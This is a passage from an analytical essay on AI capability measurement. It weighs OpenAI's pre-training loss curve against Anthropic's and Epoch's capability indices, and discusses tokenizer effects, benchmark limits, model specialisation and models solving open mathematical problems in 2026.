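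In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the sudden change. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a base model from about March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. The drop would then be a backlog of ordinary improvements arriving together, followed by larger training runs on computers that OpenAI already had. gw is not certain of this but thinks METR should have included it as the baseline explanation. Pachocki similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to AI automating the research.

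If gw is right, the pause helps us compare the two stages of training. For almost three years, OpenAI's base models improved little by this measure, while the company did more and more RL and its finished models improved a great deal.

### Doubts about the measurement

Part of the pause could be a measurement error. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this change. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens under the old tokenizer and 230 under the new one. A model that uses the old tokenizer and has a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 227.5 on the passage. A second model that predicts the passage equally well with the new tokenizer has the same total loss over fewer tokens, or 0.99 per token. Uncorrected figures could therefore hide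 progress in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would avoid the problem, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies compare models this way. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test, with permission and using the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol.

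The 2026 acceleration is harder to explain by the 2024 tokenizer change. Toby Ord, who estimated how little information RL supplies per token, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out test is small.

### Equal loss and unequal scores

Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. He objects to using loss alone as a limit because it does not depend on RL. He published Anthropic's loss curve and compared losses with scores on a capability index.

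Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty b. In the simplest form of the theory, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)), so a model two units above an item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one two units below succeeds 12% of the time. Because the method accounts for difficulty, models' scores can be compared even if they didn't all take the same tests. On the published scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

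Anthropic adapted the method for its own use. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of reference notes, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable to Epoch's. The table shows both sets of scores. Kaplan's figures are from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work*, and a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The scores in the last column are from Epoch AI.

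| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same as the other Sonnets | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same | 140 | 141.8 |

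From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, the loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 scored higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

Epoch's public scores show almost the same pattern, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal tests. The difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 Sonnet is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, but the other differences are clear. Later models extend the pattern. Mowshowitz says that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, yet GPT-5.5 scores 21 points higher on Epoch's index.

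This is strong evidence that post-training contributes much more to finished models than loss shows, but RL may not account for all of that contribution. Post-training also includes SFT, and reasoning models write much longer answers. Epoch AI let Claude 3.7 Sonnet use up to 64,000 tokens for thinking, an allowance the two earlier Sonnets did not have, so some of its gain comes from more computation per question.

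The figures also lack a fourth combination, GPT-4.5's base model with the RL that produced o3. In the chess experiments, models with a lower pre-training loss reached higher scores after the same kind of RL. If that holds for large models, GPT-4.5's score understates the benefit of its lower loss, because OpenAI released it without turning it into a reasoning model.

### How the index and the loss moved over time

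Epoch found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a heavier focus on RL. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Since September 2024, the top score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models.

The loss began to fall seven times faster in February 2026, but the index did not speed up to match. Epoch describes the reasoning models' rise on the index as linear through Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Only a few of those models came out after the change, and the index may have lost sensitivity as models approached full marks on its tests. Still, the index shows neither the slow progress in 2024 nor the jump in 2026 that would be expected under a simple version of Pachocki's view, in which general ability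 closely follows loss.

### Whether a higher score means broader ability

The index can only measure what its benchmarks test. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, whereas real work often involves other people and goals that change along the way. Such tasks also suit RL, because an RL environment needs a way to score attempts. The index therefore favours tasks that developers can train models on in bulk, even if no developer deliberately trains towards it, as Sutskever suspected some do.

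In the earlier formula, RL may have raised c, the share of benchmark tasks that training covered, without raising g, the accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, by much. Some of the gain could still come from better generalisation, since RL on mathematics sometimes helps in other subjects. Testing this requires tasks outside the benchmarks.

If two companies' models had almost the same index score but one did much better at the daily work of a research organisation, the index would be leaving out something that matters for that work. The result would not show whether pre-training or RL supplied it, because the models would differ in both. Comparing versions of one base model with different amounts of RL would be more informative.

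Internal data from AI companies suggests that benchmarks overstate what models can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The length of real tasks that AI could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect, because tests that can be marked automatically leave out the messy parts of work. He does not dispute that the models' abilities are impressive.

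### The view that models are becoming more specialised

Some people go further than Naam. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports that one of them, Andrew Ho, left OpenAI after eight months, convinced that language models generalise poorly because most economically useful skills barely appear in their training data. He says that even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds only about 30% of the time at complex bioinformatics analyses, and he expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data. Ho now sells datasets for bioinformatics and laboratory work, so he would profit if they did.

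Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that recent models are becoming more specialised. He says they keep improving at programming and difficult mathematics while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He thinks early models seemed general because their training text was broad, and that RL now adds strength only where rewards are clear and data is plentiful. This is close to Millidge's position. Hunt puts his confidence at only about 40%.

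The index is little help in judging Hunt's claim because it gives each model a single score, which cannot show whether the model improved at everything or improved a lot at code and got slightly worse at writing. Checking the claim would require repeated tests of the same everyday skills on successive models. The small RL experiments make it plausible, since scores fell slightly on some tests the models had not been trained on.

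Any decline could also be avoidable. Song and colleagues kept some ordinary pre-training text in the RL stage, and their larger model became better at predicting general text while getting barely worse at mathematics. If developers can prevent the loss of general skills this easily, recent models may be specialised mainly because companies chose to concentrate on code and mathematics.

### Open problems in mathematics

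The mathematical problems that models solved in 2026 are the best evidence that they do more than recombine familiar answers. OpenAI had been testing its models partly on unsolved problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that once the company moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. gw infers from OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pre-training, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

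No training text contained these solutions, so the models cannot have remembered them. If coverage means that the data contained the finished answer, c was zero. But published mathematics contains a huge number of methods and partial results, so many of the steps may have been in the training data. Llama's string operations were similar, because the model had learned every operation but had not encountered the combinations. Finding a long chain of steps that nobody had found before is still generalisation in any useful sense, even if every step was in the training data.

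It is harder to tell which stage of training caused the improvement. The models had both pre-training and RL, and those built on a base model with a lower loss probably differed in other ways too, such as having more or better RL. Mowshowitz raises this objection to Pachocki's argument. Everything about the models was improving at once, so a lower loss and better mathematics would have appeared together even if one did not cause the other.

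Two earlier findings support giving pre-training a large share. A solver of open problems can fail many times, because it needs only one correct proof. Its success is therefore closer to pass@k with a large k than to accuracy on a single attempt, and for the larger chess models extra pre-training could raise pass@16 more than the same amount of computation spent on RL. The index mostly measures whether a model gets the answer right the first time, which is where RL helped the chess models most. Kaplan and Pachocki could therefore both be right about the measures they chose.

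Other findings favour RL. In the arithmetic study, RL on somewhat harder problems let the model solve problems longer than any in either stage of training. Mathematics is among the easiest subjects to practise by RL, because a program can check an answer or a formal proof. An unsolved problem has an unfamiliar solution, but it is the same kind of task as millions of solved ones. Solving one shows that models can go far beyond their training in mathematics, but it is weak evidence about subjects where nobody can check the work automatically.

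The suddenness of the breakthrough is also weaker evidence than it seems, because small errors compound over a proof. If a model's accuracy per step rose from 95% to 98%, it would complete a 100-step proof in 13% of attempts instead of 0.6%, so a slight improvement at each step could look like a sudden new ability.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues, in a position paper that The Decoder describes, that language models are good at deduction and induction but cannot invent a cause for something that has no precedent in language. The solved problems count only partly against this, because proofs depend heavily on deduction and can be checked without an experiment. But a proof may also need a new construction, and a model that finds one has invented something with no precedent in its text. Neither company's loss curve is evidence about whether a model could do the same in biology or history,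 where a wrong idea may look as good as a right one for years.
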